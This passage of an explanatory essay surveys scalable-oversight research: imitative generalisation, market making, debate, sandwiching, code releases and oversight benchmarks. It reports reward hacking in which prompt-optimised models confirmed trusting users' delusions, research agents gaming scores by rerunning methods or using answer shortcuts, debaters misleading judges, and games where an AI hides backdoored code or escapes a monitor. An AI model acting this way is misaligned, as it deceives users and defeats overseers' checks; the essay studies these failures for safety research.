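- **A search procedure.** Ordinary training improves a network in many small numerical steps, but a text cannot change by a small fraction of a word. Christiano suggested that people could propose and revise texts, and that a model could learn to imitate them and search among the texts it can produce.
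- **A format for Z.** Writing out everything a large network knows might take trillions of words. Christiano considered a model that produces any requested part of the text. Barnes also considered a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would then have to notice when a note was wrong.
- **A way to consult Z.** No one can read trillions of words, so debate or amplification would have to find the relevant parts. The scheme would then inherit the problems of those methods.

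Barnes called the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Christiano feared that finding Z might be much harder than training an ordinary network. In later comments he expected Z to be about as large as the network's weights, and said the task might be "just a reframing of the original problem". Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that a model trained on N answers could give a catastrophic answer once in every 10N, and that training would probably not reveal this. Christiano agreed that the scheme ensures good answers only on average and needs a separate remedy for rare failures.

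No published experiment seems to have tested the whole scheme, and later discussions such as *Notes on Learning the Prior* are conceptual. The closest experiment is by Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They kept a model's weights fixed and had a language model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to raise its reward, which they had deliberately made flawed. In one of three settings, the model earned reward for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users, but not with those of sceptical ones.

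The resulting instructions described this trick in plain English, telling the model to correct users who consulted doctors or lawyers and to confirm the beliefs of users who followed its advice without checking. After the researchers had a language model delete such passages, the instructed model generally exploited the reward less and kept the legitimate improvements. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning.

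In June 2026 a reader of this work said it resembled imitative generalisation and that they knew of no empirical research on that scheme. Biddulph and colleagues did search for a readable text that performs well, but their score had no term for how plausible people find the text. The text also instructed a model rather than informing a person. Their results suggest that searching for short texts is now practical. The lost reward is a small example of what Christiano feared.

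### Predicting what a person will end up believing

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) is a variation on debate in which the two models have different jobs. One model, M, predicts what a person, H, will eventually believe. The other, Adv, shows H information that changes the prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the training loop works as follows.

1. M predicts the probability that H will finally give to "yes".
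2. Adv sees the prediction and writes a message intended to move it as far as possible.
3. M reads the message and makes a new prediction.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a set number of rounds.
5. H reads all the messages and states a final probability.

M learns to bring each of its predictions close to H's final probability. If M's predictions before and after a message are p₁ and p₂, Adv earns |p₂ − p₁| for that message. The name comes from financial markets, where a market maker sets prices and a trader profits from information that will move them. After training, people keep only M and ask it questions.

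Suppose the question is whether the refund code can pay twice. M's prediction starts at 10%. Adv shows how two simultaneous requests can both pass the check, and the prediction rises to 85%. Adv then quotes a code comment about a lock that is supposed to prevent this, and the prediction drops to 30%. Adv then shows that the lock opens too early, and the prediction rises to 90%, which is also H's final belief. After many such cases, M should start near 90% on a similar question, and Adv should find nothing that moves it far.

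In this exchange Adv scored 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.90. Showing H everything at once would have moved M from 10% to 90% and scored only 0.80. An Adv that plans ahead can therefore score higher by misleading H first and correcting the error later. To prevent this, Hubinger would require both models to be myopic, meaning that each optimises only its score for the current step. He proposed to enforce this by having a person inspect the models during training with help from M. He expected it to be easier to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all than how far ahead it plans.

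A commenter on the post objected that market making can settle fewer questions than debate. Suppose H must learn the sum of 1,024 numbers and can check only one addition of two numbers. In a debate, ten rounds of halving would leave H a single addition to check. In market making, H has no reason to trust Adv's subtotals and would have to check all 1,023 additions. Hubinger replied that Adv could cite M's own predictions for the two halves of the list, which M would already have learned to get right. The commenter answered that outside arithmetic there is often no clearly smaller question to rely on, and M might use two wrong answers to support each other. Both wanted experiments to settle the matter.

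The experiments since then are few and small. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version as a project for an AI alignment course. Open-weight language models played the roles, but Holmes had not yet implemented the training steps. The project showed that such models can follow the procedure, but not whether the incentives work, because no model learned from them.

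*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has language models trade on the probability that a statement is true, presenting evidence or reasoning as they go, until the price settles. The price reflects the traders' collective belief, whereas M in Hubinger's scheme predicts the belief of a person, who can be misled. The paper uses the market mainly to help several models reach an answer together, so it does not show how well market making would supervise a model that knows more than its overseer.

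Researchers at Anthropic knew of market making, since Bowman's 2023 slides list it among the sources of the company's debate agenda, but the company's published experiments used ordinary debate. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page *Market making (AI safety technique)* is a stub that lists three posts, one of them Hubinger's own.

### Adding the schemes to RLHF

The table shows what each scheme would add to an existing RLHF pipeline.

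| Scheme | What the developer would have to add | What a partial version offers |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | A critic whose comments appear beside each answer, and later a series of stronger helpers | More accurate ratings from the first critic onwards |
| Market making | Adv, a predictor of final beliefs, sessions in which H reads many messages, and checks for myopia | Arguments for raters to read, much like a critic's |
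| Imitative generalisation | A readable form of the model's knowledge, a way to search for it and a way to consult it | Little, until the search finds a text that predicts well |

A critic changes only what raters see, and the developer can switch it off if it doesn't help. Market making would be a larger change, although M resembles a reward model that predicts the opinion of a better-informed rater. The easiest part of market making to borrow would be showing raters arguments about an answer, which a critic already does. M would also be less useful to a company that sells agents, because it only answers questions.

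Imitative generalisation shares one component with RLHF, the fitting of models to human comparisons. But RLHF has no equivalent of the search for Z, and the other components of imitative generalisation are of little use without that search.

The schemes differed in more than ease of adoption. Leike worked at the company that built the critics, and finding bugs has obvious commercial value. But working at a large developer was not enough to get a scheme implemented. Barnes and Christiano were also at OpenAI when they developed imitative generalisation, with access to the same kinds of engineers and models, and their work did not lead to an implementation. Unlike Leike's scheme, imitative generalisation had no first step that was useful by itself.

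## Whether missing code held the proposals back

Researchers outside the large companies often start from a reference implementation, and none of the original proposals came with one that could train a language model. If this held the proposals back, experiments should have multiplied once someone published such code, and companies able to write their own should not have needed to wait. OpenAI, for example, trained its critic models with its own engineers and software.

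### The public releases

The table lists the main known releases for each scheme, with the year in which the scheme first appeared.

| Scheme | Public code or tool | Released by | What it runs | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Debate game website, 2018 | OpenAI | People argue about a hidden photograph | Informal games |
| Debate | Experiment code, 2024 | Khan and colleagues | Prompted models debate questions about stories | Similar experiments, mostly on other tasks |
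| Debate | Training code, 2024 | Arnesen and colleagues | A debater trains against a fixed judge | Training runs in 2026 that used other software |
| Debate | Repository with full prompts, 2026 | Wells and colleagues | A solver and a critic train against each other | Too recent to tell |
| Iterated amplification (2018) | ICE library and tutorial, 2022 | Ought | Programs that combine many model calls | No known training by amplification |
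| Eliciting latent knowledge (2021) | Code for contrast-consistent search, 2022 | Burns, Ye and colleagues | A probe learns to read a model's activations | Critical tests in 2023, reuse by AI agents in 2026 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | "Quirky" models and datasets, 2023 | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Models give wrong answers on cue | Tests of anomaly detectors in 2025 |
| Recursive reward modelling (2018) | None known | – | – | OpenAI built critics with its own software |
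| Market making (2020) | Toy demonstration, 2024 | Holmes | Models follow the steps without learning | None known |
| Imitative generalisation (2020) | None known | – | – | A loosely related experiment in 2026 |

The debate website could not train models. Irving and colleagues described it as a prototype in which people played both the debaters and the judge, so anyone who wanted to train debaters had to start from their paper's description of the game.

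Ought's *Updates* page announces its library with a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*. The library covers half of amplification. With such a library, a programmer can have a model split a question, answer the parts and combine the results, but still has to write the step that trains a model on the combined answers. It is unclear whether Christiano and colleagues ever published the code for their 2018 puzzles. That code would have been little help with real questions, because a hand-written program split the puzzles into parts.

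For eliciting latent knowledge there was no solution to release, so the code in the table runs substitute experiments.

### Code release and citations

Machine learning papers with public code tend to get more attention. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined 55,377 papers from five large conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average. At NeurIPS, one of these conferences, the most cited 1% of papers from 2016 to 2020 all had public code, according to Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*

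The advantage is smaller in studies that compare similar papers. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) cites an estimate by Goyal and colleagues, who matched comparable papers and found about 20% more citations after a code repository appeared. In *Citations of Articles With Open Science Indicators*, Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz studied 479,700 articles from all fields, each with at least one French author. Articles with shared code had 13.5% more citations after they adjusted for field, age, number of authors and other factors. An earlier study with a similar method, *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024), covered 121,999 articles, mostly from the publisher PLOS, and found no significant advantage for code. These studies cover different fields, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

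Even the smaller figures are weak evidence that publishing code causes uptake. Better-funded teams may write more influential papers and also have more time to tidy their code. More importantly for the alignment proposals, researchers release code for work that already runs. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had no trained language debater to release, and they considered the models of the time too weak to make one. Comparing their paper with one that has a popular repository is comparing an idea with a working method. The missing code may therefore result from whatever kept the idea from working.

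Citations also don't measure implementation, since researchers widely discussed debate and amplification without training models with them. Code reuse is a better measure. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how often one repository acknowledged another, and found that the most acknowledged fifth received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. Many of these repositories were for general-purpose models with public weights. Most other releases received little visible reuse, so releasing code for debate would not have guaranteed that others used it.

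Papers without code were also common at the time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues report only 40–50% for recent years, partly because they downloaded the repositories and found that some links were dead or led to an empty page.

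Researchers can often manage without the original code. Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without looking at their authors' code, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. He succeeded with 63.5%, and with 85% when the authors helped. Clear writing and informative pseudocode predicted success best. But those papers described methods that had worked at least once. The 2018 debate paper gave the rules of a game and left open how to train language models to play it, so a newcomer had to do original research as well as programming.

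### Code without users, and users without code

The best test of whether missing code held the proposals back is the code that Arnesen and colleagues published in 2024, which had been used to train a capable model by debate. The next two training projects of comparable size appeared in 2026, and both used other software. One reason may be that the 2024 code suited an experiment in which two debaters argued assigned sides about a story hidden from the judge. By 2026 researchers wanted a model to propose its own answer and a critic to attack it, which requires different turns, prompts and rewards.

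Shared data may have been more useful than shared code. Arnesen and colleagues could tune their judge because earlier studies had collected human verdicts, which would have been expensive to collect again.

Ought's library made it easier to split tasks among model calls, and splitting tasks did become common, but no one is known to have used the library to train a model by amplification. Ought itself concentrated on Elicit, its research assistant.

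The work on latent knowledge fits the explanation better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues published a criticism of contrast-consistent search about a year after it appeared. Johnston and colleagues later tested anomaly detectors on Alice-and-Bob models, although one of the three, Belrose, had helped create the original models. ARC's estimation contest supplied starter code and quickly attracted working programs. In all these cases, a newcomer could run an experiment on existing models or small networks and score it automatically. Public code seems to have helped most where the experiment was already well defined and needed few resources.

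Large companies did not wait for public code. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books in 2021, and Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate in 2023, a year before Arnesen and colleagues released their code. Google DeepMind used a proprietary dataset and training algorithm for its 2026 debate run, with a Gemini model as the debater. Kenton and colleagues note that only the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was publicly available. Public code would have been of limited use to such a team, because the team would have had to rewrite it for internal systems.

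These companies could have written debate software years earlier. The book project was arguably as complicated as a debate run, since it had several stages of training with human raters at each. So the lack of public code cannot explain why they did so little between 2018 and 2023.

### What working code would have saved

Missing code is a stronger explanation for small teams, because training two players against each other involves many decisions that a description of debate leaves open. Google DeepMind's team had to choose word limits, a learning rate, a penalty for badly formatted answers and a way to sample turns. For each update, their software picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps everything before it fixed and samples several versions of that turn. It is easier to tell which version was better because the debates are identical up to that turn.

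Wells and colleagues faced another such decision. Their software ran eight debates on each problem and reinforced whatever scored above average, so they had to choose between one average for both players and a separate average for each. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the solver wins two of the eight debates. The average over both players is 0.5, so the critic's texts score 0.25 above it on average and the solver's texts 0.25 below. Much of the signal then reflects which role the model was playing. With separate averages, a winning solution scores 0.75 above the solver's average of 0.25, and a winning critique only 0.25 above the critic's average of 0.75. Wells and colleagues used separate averages, which seemed to help in small trials. With working code, the next team would not have had to rediscover this choice.

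Their project also shows what a run costs. Wells and colleagues worked in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and trained their model on Tinker, a service that rents out computing power. The table gives their approximate figures for one training step of 512 debates.

| Use of tokens | Millions per step | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the debate so far | 5 | $0.12 | $0.60 |
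| Writing new turns | 2 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Updating the model | 4 | $0.36 | $1.44 |

Each step costs about $2.60 in total, which they put at around $2.50, so a run of 100 steps costs about $250. Comparing four set-ups with three runs each would cost about $3,000, and using a larger or newer model could cost ten times as much. Their first estimates were nearly ten times too low because they left out the eight repetitions per problem.

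These sums are small for a funded research group. At the $150 an hour that a recent Anthropic project paid experienced researchers, $250 buys less than two hours of work. Most of the expense of trying debate in 2026 was therefore probably the time spent designing the game, writing the software and finding out why a run had failed. A good reference implementation would have reduced that time.

In 2021, even perfect code would not have let outsiders train GPT-3 to debate, because OpenAI kept the model's weights private. By 2026, a small team could download a capable model and pay a service by the token to train it. Though unrelated to debate, these two developments together probably did more to help outsiders implement it than a debate repository would have.

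### Agents that write the software

AI systems can now write much of the missing code. *Paper2Code* describes a group of agents that reads a machine learning paper and produces a repository for it. Hicsonmez and colleagues put its success at roughly 45% on a public benchmark. The system starts from papers that specify a method, so it would work less well on the 2018 proposals, which leave much of the method open.

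Other agents can also search for a method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which is related to scalable oversight. The paper measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

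Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including computing. One agent combined contrast-consistent search with a new training procedure and recovered 0.93, making this one of the more successful methods. Agents can thus reuse old ideas about latent knowledge without a person porting any code.

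When the team tried another of the agents' methods outside the test environment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, the improvement was only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for example, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak model's labels.

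Wen and colleagues released their test environment, including the datasets and baseline methods. One of these methods, which they had tuned by hand, trains the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge. This is close to the first step of recursive reward modelling, so at least that step now has a public starting point.

A larger project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt allowed about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they made roughly 150 scored attempts per problem, while the researchers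 could not revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls.

The same approach worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

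Agents with these abilities could probably write and debug a debate training run, although neither project tested this. They could also compare many versions of the debate rules. At the price Wells and colleagues paid, 150 runs would cost $37,500 plus the cost of running the agents, which any company that trains its own models could afford. On mathematics problems, the agents could score each version by how many the trained model solved.

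The savings are smaller for the work that debate and amplification were meant for. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks and contrasted them with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where success is hard to measure. Without a reliable score, an agent cannot pick the best of its 150 versions, and a person has to judge research that may contain subtle errors. The agents need monitoring even when there is a score. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, in most cases because an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

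## Whether there were tasks on which to test them

Debate was already hard to test fairly in 2019, when Irving and Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wanted to use debate on questions with no other source of truth, since developers who had the correct answers would train on them directly. But without those answers, nobody can tell whether a debate reached the right one. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not.

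### What makes a task suitable

A test task needs known answers so that the experimenter can score the result. The judge must be unable to find those answers alone, or a debate or decomposition would have nothing to add. The task also needs headroom, which for a training method is the gap between a model's accuracy after training on the judge's ordinary ratings and its accuracy after training on correct answers. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, this gap was 4.7 percentage points. A task that is beyond the model offers no headroom, because better ratings would not help.

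ARC-AGI-2, one of the two datasets that Elasky and colleagues used, meets all of these conditions. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if it matches a hidden target grid exactly. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in one pairing, could solve 12.5% of the puzzles by itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which proposed the answers, could solve 62.5%, so more than a third were left for it to learn to solve.

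The example used to explain amplification, a choice between two transit systems, has no known correct answer, so nobody could score the result. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming exercises whose answers are known but could not be found by a judge who cannot program. But Elasky and colleagues reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that their models already solved nearly every exercise that had a correct label, so no oversight method could have shown an improvement.

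Irving and Askell also wanted a task to have a plausible false answer, a few facts the judge can check, and a full argument too long to fit into the debate. They didn't want honest debaters to win just because people are clumsy liars. In OpenAI's cat-or-dog game, for example, a judge could ask both players to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player would win easily, but an AI system might invent details just as fast. Irving and Askell noted that some of these requirements conflict, since a question must be easy enough to have a known answer but hard enough for a false answer to be plausible.

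### What researchers ran into

Ought had difficulty finding suitable tasks for its trials of factored cognition. In a public Q&A in August 2022, it recalled that choosing the right task had felt "about as hard as choosing the right mechanism". It had considered essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasting. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether a simpler task would have been a fairer test or whether splitting up the work was the wrong approach.

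In the film-review trial, no short quotation could expose a false claim about the characters. This may be because decomposition loses context in general, or because clues in film reviews are unusually spread out. Ought's findings depended so much on the task that it doubted they would hold in real use. Choosing tasks became easier when Ought built the research assistant Elicit, because researchers who used it had questions of their own, such as whether a medical study was double-blind. Ought suspected that choosing tasks was an underrated obstacle for many alignment researchers.

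By 2026 models were too good at tasks with known answers for those tasks to be useful tests. Wells and colleagues, who trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, asked readers of their progress report to suggest datasets. They wanted datasets that were easy to score and on which a large open-weight model could still improve, but developers had already optimised their models for many of the easily scored ones. Their own experiment had this problem even though they used only the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. When they replaced the weak judge with a stronger one, it judged almost every solution correctly from the start. Training with a critic, without a critic and on the correct answers then gave much the same results.

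Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found most of them either saturated, meaning that models had little room left to improve, or unreliably labelled. The saturated ones included HumanEval+, the original ARC-AGI and two sets of logic puzzles. The team abandoned the programming sets BigCodeBench and APPS and the mathematics set OMNI-Math because too many of the recorded answers were unreliable.

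Wrong labels do more harm as models improve. Suppose a model solves 950 of 1,000 problems, and 5% of the recorded answers are wrong. About 48 correct solutions are then marked wrong, nearly as many as the 50 that actually are wrong. A perfect judge would accept those 48 and appear to have missed almost half of the errors.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) probably makes the shortage of test tasks worse. Developers can use it to train models on any dataset whose answers a program can check, so a good test task may not stay good for long.

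### Giving the judge a handicap

Most debate experiments before 2025 had debaters argue about a story that the judge could not read. This turned part of the debate into a search for quotations and made claims unusually easy to check. A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story's plot, but a line from a refund system's code does not show whether the system can pay the same refund twice.

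In other experiments, the judge is a weaker model that sees everything. Such a judge costs little to run and can give thousands of verdicts, but its weaknesses may differ from a person's. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training, so a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in other ways. They add that the arrangement could still be realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

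The handicap can also be smaller than it seems. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 66% of the mathematics problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and overtook the judge only after some training, so early on the judge could check many answers by solving the problems itself.

The 2026 training runs also withheld the correct answers from training and used them only for scoring. This imitates a task without ground truth while still letting the experimenter check the results. However, the judge in Google DeepMind's experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Even if Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might have to solve the whole problem. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work by reducing the dispute to one small point, so this scoring rule removes some of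 its advantage.

Arcadia Alignment started with tasks that a program can check, reasoning that debate training that fails there will "almost certainly" fail on less clear-cut tasks. That is reasonable if the judge needs help with the checkable tasks. If the judge can already solve most of the problems, debate can add little, and a failure would be weak evidence against using it elsewhere.

### Sandwiching

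In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed using real human ignorance instead of an artificial handicap. She suggested choosing a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another, which "sandwiches" the model between them. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the experts only score the result at the end.

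For example, people who can't program could try to train a coding model as well as expert software engineers would. People who barely know French could do the same with a translation model. Cotra excluded games such as Go. A Go program may play moves that no person can evaluate, but the final score shows who won, so nobody has to judge the moves.

Anthropic tried a simplified version in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that often made mistakes. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The other used questions about stories from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit that didn't leave enough time to read a whole story. The table shows how many questions each group answered correctly.

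| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but they did not match the experts. They were also overconfident. When the combined vote on an MMLU question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

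Even in this experiment, some judges did too well without the model's help. Anthropic hired five people for each task and excluded one from each group because they scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY unaided. They seemed to be unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, respectively. Excluding them kept the model's ability between that of the judges and that of experts, but it also made it harder to notice when the model's help was useless.

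Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of using the model worked. People supervising a model on questions whose answers nobody knows wouldn't have this feedback. Cotra had intended people to retrain the model, but the participants couldn't, so the experiment tested whether people can get reliable answers from a model, not whether they can improve it.

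Sandwiching works only while some people are still better than the model. Cotra acknowledged that nobody could provide a standard for judging a model that outperformed everyone. She thought a method that had worked in several fields, and for people of different abilities, would probably keep working beyond that point. It may fail if the model relies on concepts that no expert has, which is the problem that work on eliciting latent knowledge addressed. Sandwiching experiments don't test this case, because the knowledge their non-experts lack is knowledge that other people have already put into words.

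Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, made scoring possible when no single expert knows the whole answer. Suppose a medical question has four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. The experimenter asks one randomly chosen specialist, who can often say only that the diagnosis from their own field is wrong. If a model avoids the rejected diagnosis on a share q of such questions, its accuracy A with K options is

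A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option on 90% of questions (q = 0.9) has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, because a correct answer is never the rejected option and a wrong answer is the rejected option a third of the time. At this accuracy, the experimenter needs about 3.9 times as many rejections as full answers for an equally precise estimate. But asking all four specialists would reveal the diagnosis, so the method makes scoring easier only on questions that people can answer together, and does not help with questions that nobody can answer.

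### Benchmarks for oversight methods

A few researchers have built datasets for oversight experiments, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its creators hoped the questions were hard enough for realistic experiments with human experts. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, examined GPQA and QuALITY as datasets that researchers commonly used for scalable oversight. By May 2026 Elasky and colleagues counted graduate-level science among the areas in which leading models succeed, so GPQA had become saturated even though it was designed for oversight.

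*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) objected that many earlier experiments used tasks, such as grade-school mathematics, that are unlike the difficult work people will need to supervise. It also objected to scoring only the verdict, which doesn't show whether the reviewer found the actual flaw. A reviewer who rejects the refund code because the variable names are untidy gets the same score as one who notices the double payment. A method that produces the right verdict for the wrong reason may fail on other code.

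Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked what was wrong with it, so an experimenter can check whether a critic found the real error. On some of the tasks, the experts still outperformed the best models of early 2025, as sandwiching requires. Recchia and colleagues say such datasets are scarce because labelling errors in long arguments accurately takes a lot of expert time and money.

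*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) focused on how to compare the methods. Most debate experiments had measured how often the judge was right, but a judge can score well on this measure without giving the model any reason to be honest. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be right just as often.

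Their measure compares two situations. In one, the model argues for the true answer and the judge gives that answer a probability p(true). In the other, the model argues for a false answer and the judge gives that answer a probability p(false). The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29, so the model does better by being honest. A gullible judge believes both with probability 1, so the difference is 0. Unlike the judge's accuracy, this measure does not depend on how often today's models tell the truth.

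The three researchers released software that runs the comparison for any method on any set of questions with known answers. In their demonstration, debate gave honesty a larger advantage than the other methods they tried, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The demonstration used 100 grade-school math problems and a single judge model, and some of the debaters had a calculator the judge did not have.

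Extra rounds of debate made no difference, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspected that the problems were too simple to need them. If test problems are too easy, debate can appear to add nothing beyond a single critique.

The benchmark also relies on models prompted to lie, and a model that learned to mislead during training may be better at it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues caution that a method might work well only on questions with known answers. Their software makes comparisons fairer, but users still have to find the questions. The two debate-training projects of 2026 used questions from other sources, MATH and a private Google DeepMind dataset.

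### Why mathematics waited until 2026

The debate experiments are roughly what one would expect if tasks were scarce. Researchers artificially handicapped the judge and repeatedly used the QuALITY dataset, and their results depended on the dataset. However, reusing a dataset also makes results easier to compare, so the reuse alone does not prove a shortage.

The shortage of tasks explains the timing less well. The 2026 training runs used mathematics, which was not a new choice, though researchers could hardly have used it with language models before about 2019. Cotra wrote that until then researchers had no access to models that could outperform people on tasks without a simple measure of success. Irving and Askell considered debate in ordinary language well beyond the systems of the day.

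By 2023, however, mathematics met the conditions. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment from that year in which Lightman and colleagues' model solved 78% of the test problems in the MATH collection. That left more than a fifth to solve, the answers were known, and a smaller model could have served as the judge. Wells and colleagues used MATH three years later, when it offered much less room for improvement. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained Claude 2 to debate about QuALITY stories.

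When Radhakrishnan complained that there were too few tasks for that project, he may have meant tasks on which debate was likely to help. Mathematics problems had known answers, but there was little evidence that arguments would help a model judge those answers better, and Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results were not very encouraging.

Anthropic's 2023 plan was to train the judge extensively on questions with known answers, whereas the 2026 projects used an existing model as a fixed judge. This is simpler but requires a judge that is competent from the start, which probably became easier to find as small models improved. A dataset is therefore suitable only if the available models are good enough to argue about its problems and judge the arguments, but not so good that they make few mistakes.

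Some teams had suitable tasks but did not train models on them. A reader of Elasky and colleagues' 2026 post suggested that the training service Tinker might make self-play experiments easier. The researchers replied that they wanted to test debate under training but that it might be expensive.

Companies could also create their own tasks, as OpenAI did when it paid contractors to insert bugs for its code critics to find. Google DeepMind had its own collection of mathematics problems that models could not yet solve almost all of. The shortage of tasks probably constrained small research groups more than the companies that could have put debate into use.

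A company can train on open-ended research without an answer key, but it would still want to know whether the training helped. Wells and colleagues suggest including some problems with known answers and periodically checking the judge's verdicts on them. A drop in accuracy would be a sign that the debaters had begun to fool the judge. But a judge that remained accurate on mathematics problems with known answers might still be accepting bad interpretations of experiments.

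## Whether the methods were unready or not yet needed

Large companies made little use of debate and amplification, and missing code and a shortage of test tasks do not explain why. One explanation is that the methods were immature, which can mean that the schemes had known flaws, that the models were too weak to carry them out, or that developers did not have a problem the schemes would solve.

### Flaws that the researchers named themselves

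For every scheme, the people who developed it had described at least one unsolved problem.

- Debate: a liar can hide a false step in an argument too long for anyone to search.
- Iterated amplification: small questions may never draw out some of what a model knows.
- Eliciting latent knowledge: no known training strategy reliably favours a truthful reporter over one that imitates people.
- Recursive reward modelling: a helper's small mistakes may grow as it helps people train the next agent.
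- Imitative generalisation: finding a readable text that predicts well may be much harder than training a network.
- Market making: the scheme needs models that optimise only the current step, and Hubinger had only a tentative way to check for this.

These problems mattered most to people who wanted a method that would never fail. In 2021 Christiano wrote that recursive reward modelling clearly breaks down in some possible situations, but that these might well arise only long after AI had transformed the world. He was not comfortable relying on that in his own research, but added that most people care more about whether an algorithm works in practice. A developer who cared more about that could have used a flawed scheme for as long as it helped, as OpenAI did when it adopted code critics without knowing whether errors would build up along a chain of helpers.

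Developers were not waiting for debate's known flaws to be fixed. Theorists published repairs to its rules in 2023, 2025 and 2026, yet both of the 2026 training projects on mathematics used simple rules without the repairs. The known flaws better explain why some of the inventors moved on than why companies did so little. Eliciting latent knowledge is the exception, because its flaw was that there was no method to use.

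### Models too weak for their roles

OpenAI was surely right in 2018 that language models could not yet debate. By 2023 these models could at least write a competent argument about a story. It is less obvious how capable the judge must be compared with the model it supervises.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied oversight in four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful function in a program, which the Guard then inspects. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and another model narrates what happens.

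The researchers gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. The probability that a Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when the Houdini leads by 400 points. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

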